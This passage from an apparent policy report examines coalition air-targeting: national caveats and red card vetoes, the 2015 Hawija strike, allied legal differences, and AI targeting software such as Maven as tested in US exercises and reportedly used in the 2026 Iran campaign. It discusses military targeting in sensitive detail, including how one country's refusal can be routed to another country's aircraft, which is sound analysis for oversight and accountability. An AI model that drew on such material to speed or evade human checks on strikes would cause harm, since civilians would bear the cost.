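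Staffs can easily misunderstand each other about who has authority for a strike. According to a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US commanders constantly use the word "authorities", although their doctrine doesn't define it. An officer who says "we have the authority" may mean that the coalition controls the aircraft, or that the aircraft's government has agreed to the strike.

### National caveats and the red card

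A national caveat is a limit that a country places on what its forces may do in a coalition. Germany kept most of its troops in Afghanistan in the north. Britain and the Netherlands at first bombed Islamic State only in Iraq, whose government had asked for help, and not in Syria. Some countries send no strike aircraft. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, complained in 2011 that every NATO member had voted for the Libya mission but fewer than a third were taking part in the strikes.

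Caveats set limits in advance, and each country also appoints a red card holder, an officer who can withhold its forces from individual strikes. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) draws on interviews with members of Danish red card teams. A central US headquarters assigns a target to a jet, and the jet's own national team must approve before it attacks. According to a summary by Utrecht University, the team includes legal and intelligence experts who ask whether they are allowed to strike, whether they want to, and whether they can with the weapons available. A country can therefore refuse a strike that its lawyers consider legal.

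A red card withdraws one country's aircraft from a strike, but the commander can still ask another country to carry it out. Suppose five countries have aircraft in range and each refuses one strike in five, independently of the others. All five would refuse only one strike in 3,125 (0.2⁵). Real refusals are less independent, since several countries will often be convinced by the same good reason to refuse. But the strike can still go to whichever country has the loosest rules.

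Targeting software could make this more likely. When one country refuses, the software can suggest the next-best aircraft within seconds, and the country that owns that aircraft may never learn of the refusal. The screen could show that another country declined, without naming that country or giving its reasons. The second country's red card holder would then at least know to look harder at the strike.

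### A red card holder without evidence

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up and destroyed 136 buildings, and reports at the time put civilian deaths at 70 or more. The Dutch parliament later called for an independent inquiry, as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025) recounts.

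The inquiry found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not verify what the Americans gave them. It also found that no Dutch military lawyer was present to advise the red card holder, according to Just Security. But the government's lawyers told a court that he had advice from a legal adviser and several liaison officers, NL Times reports. They also said he commanded the unit that carried out the bombing, so he was checking his own mission. Ministers had suggested to parliament that the red card holder was a separate person in Qatar.

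An officer who has to take the intelligence on trust can do little with extra time, and lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem here. Coalition staff had approved the target for further work on 28 May, five days before the strike, and the CIA had pointed out the residential neighbourhood next door.

The Dutch ministry has since promised to include legal and intelligence experts in approving every strike, according to Just Security. It will also tell parliament at the start of a mission what intelligence it has. The changes are sensible, but the minister acknowledged that the Netherlands will still depend on other countries for some information, NL Times reports.

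### Where allies' rules differ

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States follows many of its rules but has never ratified it.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Signed, not ratified | Party since 1998 | Party since 1987 |
| Cluster munitions | Not a party to the ban | Banned by treaty | Banned by treaty |
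| Phrase used for human control of AI in weapons | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "context-appropriate human involvement" | "meaningful human control" |

Countries that have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions may fight alongside countries that use them, but may not expressly request their use when the requesting country alone controls the choice of munition. If a British officer in a coalition headquarters picks an option from a list in the software, and that option includes an American cluster munition, the selection could count as such a request.

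Under the protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Under the US military's law of war manual, this includes objects that sustain a war, such as an oil industry that pays for it. A refinery that only earns export revenue could therefore be a lawful target for an American aircraft but not for an ally's. In practice the difference can be smaller than the texts suggest, since in 2015 British jets also bombed an oil field that funded Islamic State.

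Countries also differ on what to do when they aren't sure what a target is. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When Britain joined, it declared that this applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after an assessment. The US manual long rejected such a presumption, but a 2023 revision moved closer to it. None of these texts gives a percentage, so they don't settle whether an 80 percent chance that a truck is a launcher is enough to justify a strike.

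All three countries accept the rule of proportionality, but they differ in how they apply it and who decides. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to the British attorney general that the Pentagon had replaced its top military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. US allies may not always have stricter procedures, however. According to later testimony, the British commander in the 2003 Iraq war could approve as much expected civilian harm as the US defence secretary.

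NATO members agreed in 2021 on principles for the responsible use of AI, including that people should be able to trace and understand how a system reached its output. NATO leaves its members to apply these principles. None of the three national phrases in the table specifies how many minutes a reviewer needs or what evidence the reviewer must see, so two allies could accept the same words and still disagree about whether a 20-second check is enough.

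### One strike that needs four countries

Suppose that at 02:00 a drone from country A finds a launcher that will stay in place until 02:40. Software from country B ranks it as the top target and proposes striking it with a fighter from country C that is 15 minutes away. The fighter took off at midnight from a base in country D.

| Country | What it must know | Who may refuse | How long it takes |
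|---|---|---|---|
| A (drone) | Who will get the track, and for what kind of strike | The officer who controls A's intelligence | 2 minutes under an existing rule |
| B (software) | Whether the program works for this kind of target and image | B's government, through its terms of use, or B's officer on duty | Weeks for the terms, 1 minute tonight |
| C (fighter) | What the object is, who is nearby and which weapon the fighter would use | C's red card holder, or the pilot | 12 minutes |
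| D (base) | The purpose of the mission and the kind of target | D's government | Days before take-off, or 30 minutes for a call to the capital tonight |

If D gave its permission before take-off, the steps take 30 minutes (2 + 1 + 12 + 15), and the bomb can fall at 02:30. If D requires a call to its capital for each target and each step waits for the one before it, the strike can't happen before 03:00, long after the launcher has left.

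The staff can save time by running the steps in parallel. If the fighter flies towards the target while C and D decide, the slowest step is the 30-minute call, so the strike can happen at 02:33. But the fighter would arrive at 02:18 and circle for 15 minutes while its fuel ran down. This would put pressure on whoever hadn't answered.

The right to refuse also ends at a different moment for each country. A can't take back the track after sending it. D had its best chance to refuse at midnight, because after take-off it relies on C's promise to wait. B can withdraw its software, but the staff could still rank this target by hand. Only C can reliably refuse up to the last moment, by holding back its own aircraft, and even then the commander may find another aircraft.

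All four approvals may also depend on A's drone video, so C's red card holder should ask whether anyone has seen the launcher with a different sensor.

### Host countries in the Iran war

In February 2026 Britain reportedly refused to let US aircraft use its bases for a pre-emptive attack on Iran. *Britain blocking use of air bases Trump says would be needed* (Lendon, 2026) cites a report in *The Times* that the government feared sharing responsibility for an illegal act. The war began on 28 February, and Iran attacked countries across the region. On 1 March Britain agreed to "specific and limited defensive action" against missile facilities involved in those attacks (UK Government, 2026). On 20 March it extended its agreement to sites used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*.

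Britain thus decided which kinds of targets the Americans could attack from its bases. Whether it could refuse a particular target is unclear. A defence minister declined to say when a member of parliament asked, Langford reports in *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*. When later asked whether refuelling, intelligence support and overflight also needed permission, the minister replied only that Britain considers requests case by case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Bases* (2026).

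Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) argues that a British officer could probably keep British aircraft out of a strike but not veto an American bomber's mission. Drone Wars UK campaigns against the use of the base, but the 2003 Iraq war supports its concern. Bombers from Fairford joined a pool of aircraft over Iraq, and controllers gave them targets as needed. A host country can't check targets before takeoff if they are chosen during the flight.

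Other countries refused more broadly. Spain closed its bases and airspace to US aircraft on missions against Iran, which forced bombers to take other routes (Dawn, *Spain shuts airspace for US planes involved in Iran war*). A country under the flight path can therefore delay a strike too. Italy turned US aircraft away from the Sigonella base because the flights fell outside existing agreements and needed parliament's approval (Kington, *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*, 2026). In June, NATO's secretary general said that 500 US aircraft had used Italian bases for the offensive, which Italy denied (Público, *Italia niega que EEUU haya usado sus bases para la guerra*, 2026). To settle the dispute, both sides would need an agreed record of each flight's purpose.

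### Caveats as machine-readable rules

One proposal is to write national caveats as rules that targeting software can apply before it shows the commander any options. A rule might be "no aircraft from C outside Iraq" or "no strike by E if the estimate of civilian deaths is above zero".

Software would do this well. Suppose the coalition has 12 aircraft and 30 targets, or 360 possible pairings. Four aircraft belong to C, and ten targets are outside Iraq, so C's rule removes 40 pairings. Three aircraft belong to E, and six targets have an estimate above zero, so E's rule removes another 18. A person taking 20 seconds per pairing would need two hours to check all 360, while software would need less than a second. C's red card holder would also no longer have to refuse the same kind of strike every night.

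Britain's permission of 1 March is harder to encode. Software can check whether a bomber comes from a British base and whether the target is in Iran, but a person has to decide whether each missile facility was "involved" in attacks on other countries. Drone Wars UK asks whether an empty depot or a research centre would count. The software will treat whatever answer that person enters as a fact.

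National rules also change, and encoded copies can become outdated. After 20 March, a headquarters still using the old British rules would have blocked strikes on anti-ship missile sites that Britain now allowed. If Britain had narrowed its permission instead, the headquarters would have let through strikes that Britain had just forbidden. The second mistake is much worse, so encoded caveats need an expiry time, just as delegated permissions do.

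Governments may not want to share their caveats, because an enemy who learned them could park launchers where half the coalition can't attack. Lendon reports that Britain withholds its exact criteria for the use of its bases. A country could keep its rules on its own computer and return only a yes or no for each proposed strike, but an ally could still infer some of them from the answers. If the country's limit on expected civilian deaths is a whole number from 0 to 15, an ally could find it with four test requests by halving the range each time.

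Proportionality is hard to encode because it compares two different things, military advantage and civilian lives, and both depend on the situation. Destroying a launcher matters more an hour before an expected attack than after a ceasefire offer. A government might also refuse a lawful strike because its citizens are held hostage in the same city or because it is about to start peace talks. Programmers could assign a number to each of these considerations, but someone would still have to choose the numbers when deciding on the strike.

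The safest design would therefore show only two results, "forbidden" and "ask the red card holder". A green "permitted" label would mean only that no rule had blocked the strike, but a tired officer could easily mistake it for approval.

### When an ally's strike is unlawful

Suppose Country C's bomb hits a house and the strike is unlawful. Country A only supplied the drone track, but it could still be responsible. The usual starting point is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which a UN commission of lawyers completed in 2001. Under Article 16, a country that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helping country committed it.

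The second condition matters when allies are bound by different treaties. If A is bound by a rule that C never accepted, C's strike may not break any of C's obligations. A would then not have assisted a wrongful act, though it could still have broken its own obligations.

Lawyers disagree more about the first condition. The article requires knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the country must give the help with a view to making the wrongful act easier. On that reading, A would rarely be liable if it passed on a track in good faith and C misused it. A's position is weaker if it keeps sending tracks after seeing C use similar ones to hit several wrong houses. Human Rights Watch cites reports that in 2025 Britain paused sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it was concerned that US forces might use it for unlawful strikes.

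If liability depends on knowledge, governments have a reason not to ask what happens to their data. Human Rights Watch's argument would weaken that incentive. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires countries to "ensure respect" for the conventions, which the organisation takes to include using their influence over an ally when a violation is foreseeable. It argues that Britain showed it had such influence by limiting the targets. The British government rejects this reading and says the article doesn't oblige it to police other countries' conduct.

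A country can also be responsible for helping to start or widen a war, even if every bomb hits a legitimate target. Iran calls Britain's decision to let the US use its bases an act of aggression under a UN resolution on lending territory for an attack, according to Xinhua's *Tehran condemns London's decision to allow U.S. use of British bases* (2026). That argument works only if the US strikes were themselves aggression. Britain says it was helping to defend countries that Iran had attacked. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) criticises Britain's distinction between lawful defence and an unlawful war.

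The public record may not show A's part in the strike. The US Department of War (2026) counts civilian casualties from US-operated weapons in its annual report, even if a multinational staff planned the strike and a foreign controller guided it. If every country counted this way, the deaths in the house would appear only in C's report. To investigate its own role, A would need a record of the tracks it sent, the conditions it attached and the strikes that used those tracks. Investigating is harder if B has used A's images to train its software, because it may be impossible to tell how much the images contributed to a particular recommendation.

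### Does speed weaken the veto?

One view is that faster targeting will turn the red card into a formality. A team that needs 12 minutes per strike falls behind once the software proposes more than five an hour for its aircraft. Refusing to strike a launcher also has visible consequences if the launcher drives away and fires at an allied city. If another country can take over the strike within seconds, the team may see little point in objecting. Drone Wars UK warns that the speed of AI-generated targets worsens existing weaknesses in intelligence and human oversight.

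The opposing view is that better information would make the veto more usable. The Dutch red card holder in 2015 had days to decide but couldn't verify what he was told. If he had seen the original images, the civilian-harm estimate and other agencies' doubts, he could have asked about the neighbourhood and the amount of explosives. Software can show all this information on one screen and filter out strikes his government has already forbidden, leaving more time to review the others.

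The Hawija strike supports the second view for planned targets, where a day's delay usually does little harm. The first view is more convincing for launchers, because even a well-informed team needs the 12 minutes. Better software helps with launchers only if the ally releases the evidence along with the recommendation.

Countries should also agree in advance what happens when a red card team doesn't answer in time. In the practice Jacobsen and Andersen describe, the jet can't strike until the team approves. A commander chasing launchers may ask allies to treat silence as consent. Under that rule, more strikes would go ahead unchecked when the team was overloaded.

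## What the field experiments and exercises show

An exercise lets a coalition test before a war whether a red card team really needs 12 minutes, and whether a gateway between two networks drops the label "suspect". Since 2020, US forces have run several series of such events, often with allies. The organisers have published many figures on speed but very few on wrong targets, so the events are better evidence about the software than about the judgement of the commanders who used it.

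### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps started Scarlet Dragon in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of its headquarters. It now holds the exercise three times a year with the other services and industry, according to *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025). The corps uses it to practise every step from finding a target to firing at it, and to improve the Maven Smart System. Probasco reports that each exercise begins with basic simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the fourth exercise, aircraft dropped two guided bombs on a range, according to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*.

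More recent rounds have moved towards air defence. In December 2025, radars tracked real Apache helicopters and small drones and sent the data to corps headquarters. A rocket-launcher crew also practised loading onto a transport aircraft and received targets through Maven. In August 2026, the corps tested counter-drone sensors one by one before the next round, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*.

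In its best-known result, the corps cut the time to pass a target digitally from 743 minutes to under one. The 743 minutes came from a first attempt, which is an easy baseline to beat, and the improvement measures how well the computers were connected rather than how well anyone chose the target. Colonel O'Callaghan's accuracy figures for software and analysts, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, come from an earlier test over a smaller area.

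One of the corps' imagery specialists told St Clair that Scarlet Dragon is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom helps people try out ideas, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because nobody has to define failure beforehand.

### Whether 20 people matched 2,000

The claim that about 20 people matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 also comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that they matched its "performance" but doesn't say whether that means the number of targets, the time per target or the share of strikes on the right object. She gives no error rate for either cell. Her paper is about how the corps built the system and deliberately leaves out operational details, so the corps may have error rates that it hasn't published.

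The figure of 2,000 is doubtful. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account by Orban written during the 2003 war, describes the cell that handled urgent targets as a "25-person team". If that was one of two shifts, the cell had about 50 people.

The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) counts 1,966 people in the whole air operations centre on 21 March, close to Probasco's figure of 2,000. If Probasco's figure refers to the centre, it includes the people who planned some 41,000 sorties, scheduled the tankers and kept about 1,800 aircraft safely separated, which the corps' 20 people were not doing.

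The fair comparison may be between the corps's 20 people and the 2003 cell's 25 or 50. The cell could also call on others in the centre, and counting them would favour the corps. But the corps had extra help too, as Probasco saw several company engineers working beside the soldiers during an exercise.

The claim grew as people repeated it. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload". Chad Wahlquist of Palantir later said that 20 people now do the work of "2,000 intelligence officers", according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Probasco's paper does not support either version.

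Over 720 hours in 2003, the coalition recorded 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other targets that turned up during operations, an average of one mission every 51 minutes. It would be impressive for 20 people to match that rate, but it is far below the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders want. Their figure, however, includes targets that the staff dismiss.

Fifty of the time-sensitive missions were against Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, and four killed 42 civilians in total, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, which is based on a month of research in Iraq. US forces had located some of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within 100 metres. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not adequately estimated civilian harm for all these strikes because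 it thought there was no time. The estimates for targets planned in advance had mostly worked well.

The 2003 cell was already fast, and its worst errors came from poor evidence and skipped checks. A new cell could be just as fast and repeat those errors. The Air Force's own August 2003 report on the same kind of targeting in Afghanistan, which Human Rights Watch quotes, found "no mechanism to measure performance".

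### Project Convergence, 2020 to 2025

Project Convergence, the Army's series of large experiments, began in 2020 as part of the effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. More than 4,000 people came to the fourth main event, Capstone 4, in California in early 2024. They were from five US services and from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France and Japan, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF delivers lethality at the speed of data*. The Air Force's mobile command posts combined hundreds of data feeds into one air picture. Defense Daily's *Officials Detail ‘Monumental’ Data Sharing Between Joint Force, Allies* reported, while the event was still under way, that the Army had announced a "monumental" improvement in passing data between services and allies.

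Capstone 5 brought the same seven nations together in March and April 2025 and covered about 250 technologies. *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal* (Magnuson, 2025) describes two parts. In the first, units from squads up to a corps headquarters carried out an assault in the Californian desert, supported from the sea. In the second, higher headquarters worked through scenarios in the Indo-Pacific. Much of the equipment was real, but Chinook helicopters stood in for an aircraft the Army had not yet received, and other future equipment existed only in the simulation.

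Lieutenant General Joel Vowell said that the services and partner nations had put different systems into one common picture, but that policy still limited what they could share. The policy limit is a useful negative result, because an organiser who only wanted good publicity would have left it out.

Brown reports in *Air Force, Army shaping the future of C2, together* that the Air Force's test centre recorded how operators used the systems, then interviewed them to find out why things had worked or failed. The method is sound, but the article came out before any findings. A sergeant who took part told Brown that crews talk a lot to verify information, that this can cause delays, and that the team aims to automate the process. But these conversations may be where someone points out that a supposed launcher is actually a fuel tanker. Removing them will improve measured times whether or not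 the software makes the same check.

### Capstone 6, July 2026

Capstone 6 was the largest event in the Project Convergence series and probably the toughest. From 20 to 29 July 2026, a whole US division tested the Army's Next-Generation Command and Control system at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. About 10,000 people took part with more than 90 technologies, and four allies (Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) sent troops (Borgeson, *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, 2026). The Army said beforehand that the results would inform what it buys (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026).

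The division faced a live opponent, the cavalry regiment that plays the enemy at Fort Irwin and makes its own decisions. Simulation supplied the neighbouring divisions and enough message traffic to load the network (Borgeson, 2026, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*). The opponent jammed some of the drones' video, and soldiers got around this by flying the drones higher. The simulation team is still developing fuller models of jammed and broken networks and hopes to have more of that work ready for the next experiment.

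Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said the shared map had worked well. According to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), it showed his own soldiers and "where we perceived the enemy to be", and let him move forces and direct fire faster.

The Army could check that perception, because a training centre can record where the opponent's vehicles are. Suppose the map showed 60 enemy vehicles at noon, the enemy had 90, and 45 of the marks were within 200 metres of a real vehicle. A quarter of the marks would be false, and the map would have missed half the enemy's vehicles. Repeating the comparison every hour would show whether the map became less accurate under jamming. The Army's public statements about the event contain no such figures.

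The soldiers gave reporters a more mixed account. They liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). But hardware overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also failed fairly often, and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed.

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) found similar problems with the drones. Anduril said its Bolt-M drone was connected to the command system, but none of the soldiers the reporter interviewed said the drones they tested were connected. A commander learns what an unconnected drone has detected only if its operator reports it some other way. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew the Bolt-M, said identifying a target depended on being able to describe what he saw on the screen, and he wanted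 better optics. He had flown it less than half its advertised range. Soldiers made more flights over shorter distances because they had to share the airspace with the rest of the division.

Users may have caused some of these faults. The division kept suppliers' staff out of the training area, and a spokesman for the drone maker Teledyne said operators had received very little training. But soldiers in a war may have just as little training and no engineer nearby, so these conditions were among the event's more realistic features.

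On the day Capstone 6 ended, the Army declared the system ready to spread to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). A month before the event, the Army had picked Anduril to lead work on the shared data layer under a contract worth up to $20 billion. The Army's test command paired soldiers' comments with network logs to find the causes of problems, but told DefenseScoop afterwards that it was still working on the results and had none to share yet.

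The Army chose its supplier without the largest trial and announced the expansion before its evaluators had finished. The decision to expand may still be right, because the Army had run smaller trials for ten months and General Christopher LaNeve, its vice chief of staff, promised to drop equipment that disappointed.

### The Air Force's Capstone 2025

The Air Force runs a series of events called capstones, separate from the Army's. In November 2025, its battle laboratory at Nellis, near Las Vegas, spent five days testing AI tools for choosing targets and changing plans during a mission. Henley's *Capstone 2025*, the Air Force's account, names Britain and Canada as the allies taking part. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* adds Australia and New Zealand.

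Real operators worked on an invented scenario, which the organisers made harder by adding threats, bad weather and closed air bases and by limiting the available aircraft and weapons. The operators and their tools produced more than 300 solutions and tracked over 500 aircraft and other assets. The laboratory also got Maven to accept standard data-link messages from tactical command posts. British officers ran their own AI tool alongside the American ones, and the laboratory's commander praised this "direct comparison" but did not say which tool did better.

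Early in the week, operators noticed that Maverick, a Palantir tool that helps match weapons to targets, was making questionable recommendations. They changed the priorities they had given it, and its recommendations became more accurate. This is some of the best evidence from the events that people can catch and correct a tool's mistakes.

However, it is hard to tell how much the tool improved, because the scenario and targets were the same every day. This made the days easier to compare, but it also let people tune the tool to those targets. Suppose it handled 14 of 20 targets correctly on Monday and 19 on Friday. On 20 new targets, it might get 19 right, or only 14. The organisers could have checked this by testing the tool on an unseen set of targets on Friday afternoon.

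### Project Dynamis and the Global Information Dominance Experiments

The Marine Corps uses Project Dynamis to develop AI tools for managing a battle in short cycles. The project's fifth event ran from 3 to 20 March 2026 at five sites, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026). At Fort Carson in Colorado, Army special forces sent target data from a commercial network, through an Army division's systems, to a Marine rocket launcher. Troops manoeuvred and fired for real, but the long-range strikes were simulated.

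The Marines said that sharing the rockets' flight paths digitally had cut the time needed to clear the airspace by "up to 80%". That is the best case, and they didn't say how long clearing the airspace took before. An 80% cut would save eight minutes if it used to take ten, which could decide whether a launcher gets away, but only 24 seconds if it used to take 30. The figure also doesn't show whether the airspace was really clear. Flying a few unannounced aircraft through the simulation could test that.

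Target data crossed three networks with human oversight but "less manual input than is typical". The Marine Corps doesn't list the manual steps it removed. Removing a step like retyping coordinates would save tedious work, but it may also remove the last person who would notice that the coordinates point to a hospital. Software engineers also rewrote code during the event, which helped them fix faults quickly but means the published results describe how the system performed with its developers present.

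The Global Information Dominance Experiments are aimed at higher headquarters. US Northern Command, which defends North America, began them in late 2020, and all 11 combatant commands joined the third in July 2021. General Glen VanHerck, its commander at the time, said that software could detect changes such as more cars in a military car park and give leaders days of extra warning. The Pentagon's AI office took over the series in 2023 and has used it to connect the commands' data.

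Days of warning would give a commander far more time for judgement than a few minutes saved in a strike. But car parks also fill up for ceremonies and training courses. If the software raises 50 alarms a year and only one precedes an attack, leaders will need a way to tell which one. VanHerck's account covered the time gained but not the false alarms.

### Hedgehog 2025

More than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Estonia's Hedgehog exercise in May 2025. A group of Ukrainians with experience of drone warfare joined the opposing side and used Delta, Ukraine's system for collecting battlefield information and coordinating strikes. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a team of about ten Ukrainians had scored 17 armoured vehicles destroyed and 30 strikes on other targets in about half a day.

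An Estonian who helped lead the opposing side's drone force told the newspaper that the opposing side had put two battalions out of action in a day. He was describing the opposing force as a whole, though retellings often credit the ten Ukrainians. He called the result "horrible" for the NATO units, which had left tents and vehicles in plain view.

The organisers wanted to stress and overload the units quickly, so the heavy losses were partly intended. The exercise is good evidence that troops who don't hide from drones will be found. It can't separate the effect of Delta from that of three years of war experience, because the same Ukrainians didn't also attack without Delta. To learn what the software contributed, Estonia could give Delta to one inexperienced team and ordinary radios and maps to another.

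### The events compared

| Event | Live | Simulated or staged | Main published result | Who reported it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, since 2020 | Troops, sensors, some bombs and rockets | Targets on ranges | Target passed in under 1 minute, down from 743 | The corps | What "matched" meant, errors in full-scale rounds |
| Project Convergence, Capstone 6, 2026 | A division, a thinking enemy, heat, some jamming | Neighbouring forces, extra network traffic | "Ready to scale", with faults | The Army, and reporters on site | Accuracy of the enemy picture |
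| Air Force Capstone 2025 | Operators and tools | The battle, repeated daily | Over 300 solutions, better recommendations | The Air Force | Accuracy on new targets |
| Project Dynamis, March 2026 | Troops, some live fire | Long-range strikes | Airspace cleared up to 80% faster | The Marine Corps | Starting time, missed aircraft |
| Global Information Dominance Experiments, since 2020 | Headquarters staff and data | The crisis | Days of extra warning | Northern Command | False alarms |
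| Hedgehog 2025 | Troops and drones | The strikes | 17 vehicles and 30 other targets hit in half a day | Participants, through a newspaper | Delta's share of the result |

### Why the results favour speed

In most rows of the table, the organisation that reported the result also ran the event or wanted to buy the system. The results may still be accurate. The military knows the systems best, and secrecy limits what outsiders could test. But an organisation chooses which numbers to release, and a programme that needs money will tend to release the favourable ones. The Army was seeking nearly $4 billion for its new command system when it declared Capstone 6 a success. The soldiers' complaints became public largely because reporters spent four days talking to them.

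Time is also much easier to measure than correctness, because someone has to establish what each target really was before counting mistakes. Leaders then set goals for speed. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, said after Capstone 6 that the side that senses, processes and strikes "the fastest, wins". However, none of the 50 rapid strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 killed its target.

Officers also face few consequences for approving a wrong strike in an exercise. If a battery "destroys" a school bus on a screen, an umpire may record it. A real mistake can lead to an inquiry, end access to an ally's base and stay with the officer for life. Without these consequences, officers may approve strikes more quickly, which would make the system look faster than it would be in a war. They might instead approve strikes more quickly in a war, because fear and exhaustion may make their checks worse.

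In field experiments and exercises, the enemy is usually too easy to find. Range targets are set out to be hit, and no civilians live near them. A serious opponent would put out wooden decoys, hide real launchers under bridges and send false radio signals. Capstone 6 was more realistic than most events because it had jammers and an opponent free to choose its own actions, but much of the electronic fight can't be tested properly until simulation improves.

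Technical support also differs between events. In Scarlet Dragon and Project Dynamis, engineers helped the users or rewrote the software on the spot. In Capstone 6, the suppliers' staff stayed outside, and soldiers reported many more faults. The desert heat explains some of that difference, but Capstone 6 is still the better guide to what a headquarters will have when conditions are bad, because engineers may not be there to help.

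The exercises are still strong evidence that different services and countries can connect their systems, which engineers could not be sure of in 2020. They have also led to repairs. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and that operators switched off algorithms when accuracy dropped. That was good judgement, but nobody seems to have counted how often they judged correctly.

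### A trial of the commander's judgement

To measure judgement, an organiser could give the same cases to officers with and without the software. Suppose 20 officers experienced in approving strikes each decide 100 cases, 50 with the software and 50 with a staff using older methods. Each case an officer decides with the software also goes to another officer without it, so neither method gets the easier cases. Officers have ten minutes per case and can approve, refuse or ask for another look.

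The designers know the right answer to each case because they built it. In one case out of five they plant an error:

- The satellite photograph is two years old, and the barracks is now a school.
- Three reports of a launcher all come from one drone.
- Two tracks have swapped, so the label "launcher" is on the fuel tanker.
- The best option is missing because an old report puts a ship out of range.

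The errors should appear in both halves of the trial. Old photographs also mislead people working without software, and planting errors only in the half that uses software would bias the comparison against the software.

The number of cases matters. Suppose officers wrongly approve 20 percent of the flawed proposals without the software and 10 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organisers would need about this many flawed cases for each method:

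(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

Twenty officers with ten flawed cases each would provide 200 in total. The whole trial would take each officer about 17 hours, or two to three days, which would fit easily into an event as long as Capstone 6. In practice, the trial would need more than twenty officers, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Officers may also become more suspicious than usual if a fifth of all proposals are flawed. Putting errors in only one case out of 20 would be more realistic, but the trial would then take each officer 67 hours.

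The organisers should count the good strikes that officers refuse as well as the bad ones they approve, because an officer who refuses every strike avoids hitting a school but also leaves every launcher free to fire. The scorers should come from outside the services and companies involved, and should read each decision and the officer's reasons without knowing whether the officer used the software.

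A third condition would address the question of whether faster preparation leaves more room for judgement. Some officers would use the software on the normal number of cases, and others would get five times as many in the same period. These invented results show what the organisers might find:

| | Older methods | Software, same number of cases | Software, five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
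| Flawed proposals approved | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Good proposals refused | 15% | 12% | 8% |

Results like these would show that the software improved decisions until headquarters used it to increase the pace. An experiment that measured only speed would rank the last column best.

Mistakes should also have consequences during the trial. An officer who approves a strike on the school could spend the next hour answering an investigator's questions, while an ally withdraws its aircraft from the scenario. The organisers could run a coalition version by adding British and Canadian red card holders and giving them only the evidence that real disclosure rules allow. If those officers caught fewer planted errors than the Americans did, their governments would know how much withholding images had reduced the officers' ability to catch errors.

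## What happened when the systems were used in war

Without a trial like that, the best evidence on how officers make decisions with this software comes from wars, though most of the records are secret. According to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick priority targets and help choose weapons for the air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

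### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. It claimed all of them were legitimate military targets, but *The New York Times* and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

These strike counts don't measure the software's contribution alone, because they also depend on how many aircraft, missiles, tankers and crews a force has. A force can strike at a high pace without AI. In 2003 the coalition in Iraq used nearly 20,000 guided bombs and missiles in about a month, without any software like today's Maven. That figure isn't directly comparable with the strike counts, because one target can take several bombs.

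Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has claimed that AI turns hours or even days of work into seconds, which may be true of single tasks. Suppose that preparing a target takes ten hours, including one hour of searching databases. Software that does the search in ten seconds makes that step 360 times faster, but the whole job still takes about nine hours. To make the whole job ten times faster, the software would have to remove nine of the ten hours, including some when people check the evidence.

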